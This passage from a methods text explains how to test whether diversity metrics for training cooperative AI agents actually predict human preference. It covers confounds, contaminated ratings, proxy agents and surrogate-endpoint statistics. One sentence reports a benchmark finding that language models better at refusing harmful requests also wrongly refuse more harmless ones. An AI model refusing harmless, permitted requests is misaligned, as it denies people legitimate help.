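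Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original conditions ignore measurement error and lack significance tests. Their updated version estimates each construct from several items, removes the measurement error, and tests each condition formally. They demonstrate it on 18,047 students, a larger sample than any existing set of Hanabi agents.

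### Five rival explanations for a diversity score

Skill is only one of the things that could raise both a population's diversity score and people's opinion of the agent trained with it.

| Rival | How it could raise both | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Faster partners raise any score based on event counts, and an agent that trains with them may play better | Compare populations with similar self-play scores |
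| Randomness | Random moves raise population entropy, and practice with erratic partners may make an agent more tolerant of mistakes | Separate differences between partners from the randomness of each |
| Population size | Larger populations can be more varied, and also give the agent more partners to learn from | Give every population the same number of members |
| Episode length | Longer games call for more kinds of action, and competent agents last longer | Compare agents over the same number of turns, or in the same states |
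| Training compute | More training gives partners time to develop different habits and also improves the final agent | Fix the total number of training steps |

Population size and compute are hard to separate. If every agent gets the same amount of training, as in the experiments by McKee and colleagues, larger populations use more compute. If total compute is fixed instead, each agent gets less training as the population grows. Comparing populations of the same size avoids both problems. The developer should also train every population in the same kitchens, since variety in the kitchens could also produce better partners.

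A measure of a language model's ability can mostly reflect the model's size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed public leaderboard results with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores. The analysis found one dominant "ability" that appeared to be little more than model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with room for measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new ability estimates predicted results on unfamiliar tests more accurately than estimates from an approach that ignored measurement error.

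Episode length matters in Hanabi because the game ends when a team loses three lives. HolmesBot and RandomBot rarely play a card they know to be unplayable, and Siu and colleagues suggest this is because both bots' games end before they have learned much about their cards, rather than because they play sensibly. When Siu and colleagues left out HolmesBot as well as RandomBot, the correlation between knowingly playing an unplayable card and people's ratings fell from 0.058 to −0.155, the direction one would expect if people dislike the mistake.

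### How the Hanabi metrics overlap

Readers can check how far the metrics overlap using the published averages for the eight agents. Action-response entropy applies the action entropy formula to pairs of moves, each made up of a partner's action and the agent's response.

| Agent | Action entropy | Action-response entropy | Self-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomBot | 2.912 | 4.109 | 1.180 |
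| HolmesBot | 2.560 | 4.271 | 20.684 |
| SmartBot | 2.727 | 4.636 | 23.288 |
| AP+Aux | 2.653 | 4.579 | 23.128 |
| OP+Aux | 2.737 | 4.688 | 23.896 |
| OBL1 | 2.760 | 4.763 | 21.268 |
| OBL2 | 2.821 | 4.736 | 23.428 |
| OBL4 | 2.800 | 4.727 | 24.168 |

The next table gives the correlations calculated from these values.

| Pair of metrics | All eight agents | Without RandomBot | Without RandomBot and HolmesBot |
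|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy and action-response entropy | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Action entropy and self-play score | −0.54 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Action-response entropy and self-play score | 0.81 | 0.59 | −0.26 |

Without RandomBot, the two entropies rank the agents almost identically, in part because of how they are defined. The entropy of a pair of moves equals the entropy of the response plus the uncertainty about the partner's move once the response is known, so one metric is largely part of the other. If both predict people's ratings, the two results should count as closer to one finding than two.

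RandomBot hides the overlap because it has the highest action entropy and the lowest action-response entropy. It loses so quickly that its partners mostly make early-game moves, such as giving hints.

Action entropy and self-play have a correlation of 0.63 across the seven agents, but this depends heavily on HolmesBot, which has the lowest value on both metrics. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.14. Even with HolmesBot, the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.24 to 0.94. The published values are therefore not enough to tell whether action entropy and skill are correlated among competent Hanabi agents, let alone which of the two people respond to.

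There are possible confounds besides skill. Among the same seven agents, action entropy correlates at 0.83 with how often an agent plays a card that must be playable given the agent's information, and at −0.72 with instantaneous coordination. Siu and colleagues tried to separate the metrics by putting them all into one regression, but the correlations between metrics made the estimates unstable. They attribute these correlations to using existing agents from the literature instead of designing agents for the experiment.

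### What a metric adds beyond skill

A metric has incremental validity if it improves a prediction that other measures already make. Partial correlation tests this by removing from both the metric and the rating whatever skill can predict, and correlating what is left. For a metric x, a rating y and a measure of skill z,

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

In the invented matrix, the partner rating correlates at 0.45 with the diversity score and at 0.50 with self-play, and the diversity score and self-play correlate at 0.60. The partial correlation between the diversity score and the partner rating, controlling for self-play, is therefore (0.45 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √(0.64 × 0.75), or 0.22. Self-play alone explains 25 per cent of the variance in partner ratings, and adding the diversity score raises this to 28.5 per cent. With 24 agents, the interval around 0.22 runs from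 −0.21 to 0.58. The developer would need about 166 agents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a partial correlation of this size.

The same formula gives a rough answer for Hanabi. With all eight agents, holding self-play constant changes the correlation between action entropy and the teamwork rating from −0.086 to 0.21, because RandomBot's lack of skill then accounts for much of its poor rating. Without RandomBot, holding self-play constant lowers the correlation from 0.301 to 0.25, while self-play's own correlation with the rating is only −0.03 once action entropy is held constant. People seem to like something about the high-entropy agents that self-play doesn't capture.

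These figures are approximate because they combine correlations across hundreds of ratings with correlations across a few agents. The larger problem is again the small number of agents. If a quarter of the variance in ratings lies between agents, the partial correlation across the seven agents' averages is 0.53, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.94. With one control, a partial correlation has to reach 0.81 to be statistically significant with seven agents, or 0.75 with eight. Seven agents are too few to control for all five rivals, because the metric, the rivals and a constant make seven coefficients, which can fit any seven averages perfectly.

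Even a sample of 25 models may be too small for this check. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared language models' reports of their own responsiveness with ratings of their answers. The self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models, but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. Length and formatting did not explain the agreement between models, since the partial correlation was 0.67 after controlling for those features and the rate of exclamations. However, Contreras could not rule out that a single common factor influenced all three sets of scores.

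### Noisy controls

Adding more agents would not fix a poor measure of skill. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In their simulation of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, the analysis using these ratings found a statistically significant but false relation 92 per cent of the time. Larger samples make this error more likely because they make it easier to detect the part of the temperature effect that the ratings missed. Perrett and Kanopka (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, note that researchers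 often overlook the assumption that they have measured every confounder without error.

Self-play scores are reliable in the narrow sense that they can be averaged over as many games as needed. They are less reliable as a measure of general skill, because an agent may score well by relying on private conventions. If true skill accounts for only two thirds of the variance in self-play scores, skill alone could produce the whole correlation of 0.45 between diversity and partner ratings in the invented matrix. Diversity's apparent contribution of 0.22 would then be spurious.

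The developer should therefore combine several measures of the agent's skill, such as its self-play score and the time it needs to make a soup with a scripted cook. These measures should not include its score with people. Diverse training is supposed to help by raising that score, so holding it constant would remove the benefit that the metric is meant to predict.

Careful design can do more than a statistical correction. Training populations requires no people, so the developer could train 60 of the same size, with the same number of steps and in the same kitchens, then select 24 across which diversity is unrelated to the combined measure of skill. Any correlation between diversity and people's choices would then be much harder to attribute to skill. Some other quality could still explain it, because, as Campbell and Fiske warn, researchers can distinguish a construct only from the alternatives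 they measured.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to AI benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a scoring rule. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Desai and colleagues could not build a complete matrix, because benchmark designers do not measure every construct by every method. Instead, they labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and compared how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the better models and another four on which scores depended more on following an answer format than on ability.

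Among the remaining 48, knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within either group agreed with each other, so the two labels may describe one ability. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they shared a label. In the clearest case, models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to wrongly refuse more harmless ones.

Scoring format strongly influenced how much benchmarks agreed. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared concept and a shared format each contributed to agreement. Format had twice the weight of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they defined format only by whether a language model did the scoring, its weight was 0.526 and concept no longer contributed. Similarly, a bias benchmark's results for gender bias resembled its own results for racial bias more than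 they resembled another benchmark's results for gender bias.

BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, appeared to measure reasoning. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Rankings of models by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so a model that has only improved at reasoning may appear to have become less biased.

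This test would suit a population-diversity score. The developer would compare the score's average correlation with several measures of partner quality to its average correlation with several measures of skill. Desai and colleagues could do this because they had 53 models, but they caution that general ability may drive many of their correlations. They suggest removing the main shared dimension from every benchmark before comparing them, but leave that step to future work.

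### When a construct has many sides

Two good measures of the same construct can correlate weakly. Desai and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, using the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies. The score adds up five signs that need not correlate with each other, and a weak correlation would not be a reason to drop one of them. Safety and partner quality may be similar. An agent can be predictable without adapting to its partner, so a metric that tracks adaptability well could correlate weakly with an overall rating. When two measures fail to agree, Campbell and Fiske advise considering that neither works, that only one works, or that the construct is not a single thing.

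If partner quality has many sides, that could explain why a metric correlates weakly with other measures of it, but not why the metric correlates more strongly with skill. BBQ accuracy, for example, is suspect as a measure of bias because it correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, and the many sides of bias don't explain that difference.

A developer who believes that partner quality has several aspects can also test that belief. If the diversity score is supposed to track adaptability, the developer should state this in the written plan before anyone plays, because a developer who raises the point only after seeing a low correlation could defend any metric that way. The score should then correlate more strongly with ratings of "it adjusted to what I did" than with ratings of "the partner was predictable" or of skill.

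## Keeping the human criterion free of contamination

The checks so far test the metric on the assumption that people's judgments are sound, but those judgments can be faulty too. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after learning that the employee got a top score on a reasoning test. Knowing the score may influence the rating as much as the employee's ability does. The test then appears to predict good decisions even if it doesn't.

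This is criterion contamination, which means that a criterion includes something that does not belong in it. It is one of four kinds of criterion bias in a list that SIOP adapted from Brogden and Taylor (1950), *The theory and classification of criterion bias*. Brogden and Taylor complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but gave little thought to how they constructed the criteria. With AI partners, the contaminant can be the training metric itself or something that rises with it, such as a bonus payment.

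### How a useless metric can reach a correlation of 0.45

Random error moves ratings up and down regardless of the metric, so it weakens the correlation between them. Contamination by the metric always pushes ratings towards agreement. Let Q be an agent's true quality and M its value on the metric, both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If some of the metric leaks into the recorded rating Y, then

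Y = Q + cM

where c is the size of the leak in standard deviations. If quality and the metric are unrelated, Y has a variance of 1 + c² and a covariance of c with the metric, so their correlation is

r = c / √(1 + c²)

A leak of half a standard deviation produces a correlation of 0.5 / √1.25, or 0.45. With 24 agents, a correlation of about 0.40 is enough for statistical significance, so this useless metric would pass the test more often than not.

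If quality and the metric have a true correlation ρ, the formula becomes r = (ρ + c) / √(1 + c² + 2cρ). The table shows the values of r the developer would see.

| True correlation | Leak of 0.25 | Leak of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

With the larger leak, even a metric that favours worse partners looks mildly useful.

Collecting more ratings doesn't fix contamination. Suppose the random error in a single rating has six times the variance of true quality. A metric unrelated to true quality, with a leak of 0.5, then correlates at 0.19 with single ratings and at 0.43 with averages of 60 ratings, because averaging reduces the random error but not the leak.

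An irrelevant influence on ratings that is unrelated to the metric usually lowers the correlation between the two. For example, if one agent always wears a hat in a colour people like, its ratings go up even though the hat doesn't make it a better partner. Collecting more ratings won't fix this, but shuffling the hats among the agents for each participant will.

### What people know about their partner

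People may rate a partner higher because they have heard that it is the new one or did well in tests. Hiding the training method from participants, as Kang and colleagues did, prevents this. Whoever runs the sessions should also not know the method, since an encouraging remark or a lenient decision about a faulty recording can favour an agent. One colleague can compute the diversity scores and give the agents random codes, and another can run the study and prepare the data without knowing what the codes mean.

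The developer can measure the effect of a label by describing the same agent to half the participants as a high scorer and to the other half as a low scorer. The agent plays the same way for both groups, so any reliable difference in their ratings comes from the description. In an ordinary study, the warning sign is a clearly stronger correlation between the metric and the ratings among people who knew the score. Asking participants to guess which agent the researchers favoured is less informative, because they may guess correctly from how well it plays.

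### Paying people for points

Researchers often pay for performance so that participants take the game seriously. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), 130 students received 50 yuan each, plus 5 yuan for every kitchen in which they reached a target score. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), Li, Shi and colleagues paid participants 7 dollars plus a bonus of up to 3 dollars, and asked them about trust and fluency after each round. A partner that scores well earns participants more money, and they may rate it as more trustworthy out of gratitude. If the metric predicts points, as self-play scores often do, this effect raises its correlation with the ratings.

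In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) kept bonuses from influencing ratings by paying all 73 participants a flat 11 dollars. With flat pay, however, some people may stop trying. A compromise is to base each person's bonus on how well they do compared with others who had the same partner, which rewards effort without rewarding the luck of getting a strong agent. To test whether bonuses affect ratings, a developer can randomly assign people to flat pay or a points bonus and check whether ratings follow points more closely in the bonus group.

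### When the score belongs in the judgment

A person who likes a partner because they delivered many soups together has a good reason for liking it, so removing every influence of the score would remove part of what people value. As a practical rule, an influence is contamination if it can change the judgment even when the partner plays the same way. By this rule, a label is contamination, but satisfaction with a smooth and productive round is not.

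A visible score counter is harder to classify. It shows people a real result of the partner's play, and it belongs in the study if users of the finished product will see one too. Wang and colleagues' instruction to rank agents by performance is a bigger problem because it told participants what to value. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, the 60 volunteers played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped before being told to score as high as possible, so that instruction could not affect the rankings.

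The intended use also matters. If the finished agent will work with people paid by output, its effect on their earnings is part of its value, and a points bonus makes the study more realistic. In the Hanabi study by Attig and colleagues, students learned which partner had been human just before giving their ratings. Some of the human's 0.4-point advantage may be due to that knowledge, but users of a real product will usually know that their partner is an AI. A developer comparing AI agents needs to hide from raters only what users won't know, such as the training method and the value of the metric.

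Luck can affect how people judge an AI partner. An easy shuffle in Hanabi raises the score with any partner, and people may like the agent they were playing with more as a result. Dealing every agent the same set of shuffles removes this influence.

### Choosing the data after seeing the metric

Even if every rating is honest, a developer who already knows the metric's values can contaminate the criterion by choosing which ratings to include. Suppose the metric is useless and the developer tests it separately in five kitchens. If the five results are independent, the chance that at least one is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). If the developer then keeps only the ratings from that kitchen, on the grounds that it was the most realistic, the metric will appear valid even though the result is due to chance.

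Excluding participants can have the same effect. Li and colleagues had 119 participants and removed those who were inactive or failed trap questions, which are easy for anyone paying attention. The degrees of freedom in their statistical tests imply that 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings. Such exclusions are normal and often necessary, but people may become inactive because their partner is unbearable, and excluding them then removes the harshest opinions of the worst agent. A developer should check whether exclusions are more common with some agents than others, and whether including the excluded people changes the result.

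The usual protection is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan before they collect data. The developer's written plan already specifies the kitchens and the diversity formula. It should also set the rules for excluding participants and state which trained copy of each agent they will be paired with, because training runs differ and researchers may be tempted to pick the best one. Zhang and colleagues trained eight copies with each method and drew one at random for each participant.

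### How a human proxy agent works

A human proxy agent needs no payment and hears no labels, but it depends on how its builders turned recordings into a program. Most proxies come from behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a classification problem. For every moment in a recorded game, the program receives a description of the situation and has to predict the player's next move. Training minimises

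loss = −average of log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the program gives to aₜ, the move the person made in situation sₜ. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 for that move, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The loss depends only on matching moves, so the program gets no credit for finishing a soup.

A clone's small errors compound because it learns only from situations that people reached. If it makes an uncharacteristic move one time in 20, it has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 60 moves without one (0.95⁶⁰). Each such move can lead to a situation that isn't in the recordings, where the clone's next prediction is less reliable.

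Carroll and colleagues had about 18,000 time steps of recorded play per kitchen. Their clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that makes a stuck clone move at random. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) describes cloned Overcooked agents that stand in one place most of the time, and explains that the random move comes after more than three steps without progress.

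The rule could easily mislead a developer who tests a diversity score. Erratic training partners raise population entropy, and they also prepare an agent for a proxy that moves at random. Population entropy could therefore predict scores with the proxy because of the random moves added to repair it, even if no person plays at random.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stronger proxies for Hanabi from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. Cloning alone was still fragile. When the three-player clones played with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives and scored zero in about 71 per cent of games. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued training the clones in self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from the original:

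loss = (1 − λ) × game loss + λ × KL(clone, proxy)

The KL term measures how far the proxy's choices have moved from the clone's, and λ sets the balance between playing well and staying similar to the clone. The share of three-player games that scored zero fell to about 0.3 per cent. The two-player proxies matched the recorded player's move 63 per cent of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the clones they started from, so becoming more skilled made them somewhat less accurate as imitations. Their general habits stayed close to people's. When a hint token was available, they gave a hint on 45 and 48 per cent of turns, compared with 47 per cent in the recordings.

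All of these recordings come from an online community whose members share conventions. The average score in the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released was 23.37 out of 25. The proxies may be good substitutes for such players, but a developer would learn little from them about newcomers. Dizdarević and colleagues also leave the most direct check, having people play with the proxies, to future work.

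### Human behaviour that proxies miss

Testing agents with a proxy can miss a difference that appears when they play with people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compares several Overcooked agents, including one trained with Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which gives each training partner its own private preferences. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, this agent averaged about 107 points with cloned proxies, and an agent trained with a maximum-entropy population averaged about 110. With people, the hidden-utility agent was clearly better. It also passed onions across the middle counter more often, which saves a long walk. The proxies' paths covered only a narrow part of the paths that people took.

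The recordings also have a limitation that more data of the same kind would not remove. They usually show two people playing together, and people may behave differently with a program, for example by testing what it can do or giving up on it sooner. The Hanabi proxies keep track of the moves in the current game and can respond to an unexpected one, but unlike people, they do not learn a partner's habits from one game to the next.

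### Test partners that resemble the training partners

A proxy or any other simulated test partner is a poor substitute for people if it behaves like the partners the agent trained with. Wang and colleagues warn that this tends to happen when the same method produces both the training and test partners. An agent can then score well because the test is familiar.

The Hanabi proxies show how much contamination can matter. Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent as the best response to a clone made from the small set of games they released, and it averaged 19.41 points with the two-player proxies. When they made the clone from the full set, which they had also used to build the proxies, the average rose to 22.59. An agent trained with off-belief learning and no human data scored 21.04, so access to the full set changed which method ranked first. Part of the gain may be real, since an agent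 also learns more about people from more games, but a test with these proxies cannot separate that part from the gain due to sharing data with them.

For this reason, Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies and most of the recordings private. Other researchers must preregister to get a key for a single evaluation of 1,000 games, so they cannot keep adjusting an agent until it suits the proxies.

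Excluding individual partners from training protects against contamination less than excluding the method that produced them. Li and colleagues tested their agent with 12 unfamiliar partners that had each learned to favour certain tasks, but the same method had produced one of the three populations used in training. Their agent averaged 431 points, and the runner-up averaged 323. They report that their agent led in most kitchens whichever population it had trained with, so the shared method is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

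The toolkit by Wang and colleagues has a similar weakness. It creates test partners by rewarding them for particular events, and Hidden-Utility Self-Play creates its training partners in nearly the same way. The toolkit may therefore favour that method, though it ranked the method only one place higher than people did in one kitchen and the same in the other.

If an agent's lead depends on overlap between its training and test partners, the lead shrinks when the test partners come from a different source. Kang and colleagues checked for this by also testing their agent with partners from other training methods, and it still came first. Another check is to measure how far each test partner is from its nearest neighbour among the training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* includes a similar comparison for handwritten test partners, based on how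 often certain events happen. In a kitchen with tomatoes, the average distance to the nearest other partner was 1.90 for the handwritten partners and 0.70 for the training partners. With a partner that only puts tomatoes in the pot, the hidden-utility agent scored 278 points and its rivals scored between 16 and 23.

The same researchers designed the training method and wrote the test partners, and both reflect their idea that people have favourite ingredients. The test can show that the agent handles partners with favourites, but not that people have them. A separate team that does not know the training method would be more likely to write partners with other quirks.

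Even independent simulated partners share the simulator used in training. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained agents on a mixture of situations that included ones they might encounter with unfamiliar partners. They concluded that most failures with new partners in Overcooked occur because the agent has never seen the situation, and that more sophisticated coordination problems play a smaller part. A diverse population exposes an agent to more situations, so a diversity score can predict results with simulated partners for this reason alone. This exposure also helps with human partners, because an agent that freezes in an unfamiliar situation is a bad partner for a person too. But it may be little evidence that the agent can work out what a person wants.

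### Studies with both proxies and people

Two studies from 2026 tested Overcooked agents with cloned proxies and with people, and in each study the same method came first with both. Kang and colleagues compared seven methods, and state blocking came first in all five kitchens, both with the proxies and with people. People also rated it highest for fluency and collided with it least often per delivery. Zhang and colleagues compared six methods with people in two kitchens, and their own method won. It trains both the partner population and the final agent in thousands of generated kitchens. People also found it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It came first with the test proxies too, even though Zhang and colleagues had cloned them from only three to five recorded games per kitchen.

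Proxies no better than chance would pick the right winner in both studies about one time in 42 (1/7 × 1/6). That is encouraging, but both winners were the researchers' own new methods. A method that won with proxies and then lost with people would be harder to publish, so published studies probably make proxies look better than they are. Picking a clear winner is also easier than ranking close competitors, and in Counter Circuit the proxies failed to separate two agents that people could tell apart. Proxies are therefore reasonable for deciding which agents people should test first, but people are still needed to make the final choice between good agents.

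Zhang and colleagues also used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the diversity of four partner populations. In both kitchens where people played, the population behind the winning agent had the lowest divergence, at 0.245 in Coordination Ring and 0.334 in Counter Circuit. The most diverse population scored 0.456 and 0.493. A developer who chose the population with the highest score would have rejected the agent that did best with people. The winning agent had also trained in far more kitchens than its rivals, so the result shows only that other differences in training can outweigh partner diversity, not that diversity is harmful.

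## Testing whether gains in the metric carry over to people

The developer may now have clean ratings and a clear correlation across 24 agents, where people tend to choose those from more diverse populations. The obvious next step is a training method that raises diversity further, but people may not prefer the agents it produces, because the correlation describes only agents that already exist. If people like those agents for some other trait that accompanied diversity, the new method could raise diversity without producing that trait.

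Medical researchers face the same problem. Learning whether a drug prolongs life can take years, so they look for a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that can replace the outcome patients care about. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a candidate from breast cancer, which is whether any cancer remains in the tissue surgeons remove after drug treatment. In 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining cancer relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But treatments that cleared the cancer in more patients did not reliably do more to prevent relapse and death. Differences in clearance between treatments explained only 3 per cent of the variation in their effects on those outcomes.

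Some surrogates do work. In eight trials of drugs for another group of breast-cancer patients, the drugs' effects on how long patients lived without disease explained 85 per cent of the variation in their effects on survival. Medical statisticians have developed tests to distinguish surrogates that work from those that don't, and their terms translate as follows.

| Medicine | AI partners |
|---|---|
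| Treatment | A change of training method |
| Patient | One trained agent |
| Marker, or surrogate endpoint | The training metric |
| Outcome | The human criterion |
| Randomised trial | A comparison of the old and new methods with people |

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined a surrogate by what researchers can conclude from it: a test of whether the treatment affects the marker must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. For AI partners, his criteria become four conditions:

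- The new training method changes the metric.
- It also changes the human criterion.
- The metric is related to the human criterion.
- For agents with the same value on the metric, the training method makes no further difference to the human criterion.

The last condition is the demanding one. A developer can check it with a regression,

human criterion = a + b × metric + c × new method

where "new method" is 1 for agents from the new method and 0 for the rest. If the metric captures the whole effect, c is zero. Suppose people rate the new agents 8 points higher on average, but only 1 point higher than old agents with equally diverse populations. Most of the benefit then seems to run through diversity. If the difference stays at 7 points, most of it comes from something else.

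In *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain why this regression can mislead even in a randomised trial. Randomisation makes the treatment groups comparable, but the marker's value is determined afterwards, and other factors can influence both the marker and the outcome. Similarly, a lucky training run may produce both a varied population and a skilful agent. With few agents, c may also be close to zero by chance. Buyse and colleagues consider the criteria conceptually important but write that these criteria have not led to convincing claims of surrogacy.

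Prentice's condition can hold in every experiment even when gains in the metric do not predict gains with people at all. Schultzberg (2026) proves this in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, which applies surrogate statistics to automatic tests of AI products. For example, each training change might affect people's results only through diversity, but extra diversity might help in half the kitchens and hurt in the other half. Conversely, gains in the metric can match gains with people exactly even when Prentice's condition fails in every experiment.

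### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a marker that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the patient's outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues recount the case of a drug against ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heart rhythms associated with cardiac death. The drug reduced the arrhythmias and won approval, but later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death.

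Their paper lists three ways the paradox can arise, and each has a counterpart in training AI partners:

- The treatment may also act on the outcome directly, in the opposite direction. A diversity bonus could make partners more varied, which helps, but also so erratic that the agent learns never to rely on anyone.
- Something else may influence both marker and outcome. If longer training produces both diverse populations and good agents, a method that reaches the same diversity with less training can raise the metric and lower people's ratings.
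- The marker may improve for some patients and the outcome for others. If divergence rises by 0.20 in four open kitchens, where it makes no difference, and falls by 0.05 in a divided kitchen, where it matters, the average rises by 0.15 and people are worse off.

Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive correlation does not rule any of this out, according to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026). *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that Prentice's definition does not rule it out either without further assumptions.

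According to Buyse and colleagues, arguably the most important complication is that doctors see the marker and act on it. If they give stronger drugs after surgery to patients whose tumours remain, those patients may survive as long as the others, and even a perfect surrogate can stop predicting survival. Similarly, a developer who gives extra tuning to agents from low-diversity populations before people meet them would hide a real benefit of diversity.

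### Comparing gains across several experiments

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a more direct test in 2000. They collect several randomised trials and examine whether treatments with larger effects on the marker also have larger effects on the outcome. For agent j in comparison i, the model is

metric = mᵢ + αᵢ × Zᵢⱼ + noise

human criterion = hᵢ + βᵢ × Zᵢⱼ + noise

where Z is 0 for the old training method and 1 for the new one. The gain in the metric is αᵢ, and the gain with people is βᵢ. In its simplest form, the trial-level R² is the squared correlation between the two gains across comparisons. The full version also uses mᵢ, the average metric under the old method, to predict βᵢ.

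Each comparison needs its own baseline. If the developer tests six new methods against a single old one, subtracting the old method's scores from all six doesn't change the correlation between the metric and human judgments, so the developer would just be correlating existing agents again.

### An invented example with six comparisons

All the numbers in this example are invented. Six times, the developer changes the training in a way that should make the partner population more diverse. Each time, 400 people play with one agent trained the old way and one trained the new way, then choose between them. The gain with people is the new agent's share of the choices minus 50 per cent.

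| Comparison | Gain in divergence (hundredths of a bit) | Gain with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | −2 |
| C | 6 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 3 |
| E | 10 | 11 |
| F | 12 | 9 |

The best-fitting line is

predicted gain with people = gain in divergence − 2

and the trial-level R² is 0.59, which looks respectable. Now the developer has a seventh method that raises divergence by 10 hundredths of a bit. The line predicts a gain of 8 points with people, but the developer needs to know how far the actual result could be from 8. A 95 per cent prediction interval gives the answer:

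prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here n is the number of comparisons, x is the new gain in divergence and x̄ is the average of the earlier gains. The typical distance of the results from the line, s, is 3.46 points, and t is 2.78 for six comparisons. The interval is therefore 8 ± 10.9, or −2.9 to 18.9, so people could well like the seventh method less.

With these six comparisons, the slope of the line is so uncertain that the lower end of the interval stays below zero however large the gain in divergence. Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse introduced the term surrogate threshold effect for the smallest gain in the marker that makes a benefit sufficiently certain, and here no such gain exists. With 24 comparisons that had the same slope, range and scatter, the interval for the seventh method would run from 0.6 to 15.4, and the threshold would be about 9.5 hundredths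 of a bit.

More participants would also help. With 400 people, the gain in each comparison has a standard error of 2.5 points, which accounts for about half of the variance around the line. The other half would remain however many people took part, because equal gains in diversity don't always bring equal gains with people.

Schultzberg applied this kind of analysis to data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Across 183 headline changes, gains in the rating explained about 2 per cent of the variation in gains in clicks, even after a correction for sampling noise. To keep the risk of a useless or harmful change at 10 per cent or less, the rating would have had to rise by 134 points, which is impossible on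 a 100-point scale, so every change would still need a test with readers. Clarity and clicks are different goals, which probably explains much of the failure, but a developer who uses diversity to predict preference may be making a similar mistake.

### When an established surrogate stops working

A relationship found across trials holds only for the kind of change those trials tested. Buyse and colleagues report that in ten early trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time until the disease worsened explained 98 per cent of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46 per cent. Patients in the early trials had few options once the disease worsened, whereas later patients could get other effective drugs, which also affected how long they lived. Buyse and colleagues add that a drug that works in a new way may not follow the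 old relationship at all.

Mixing different kinds of change can also create a relationship that isn't there. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes in which gains in the marker explain nothing within either group, but pooling the groups gives an R² of 0.81. This could easily happen with AI partners if changes to the partner population have small effects on both divergence and preference, and changes to the training kitchens have large effects on both. The combined data would show a strong relationship even if divergence didn't predict preference within either group. The developer should therefore decide which changes belong together before calculating anything.

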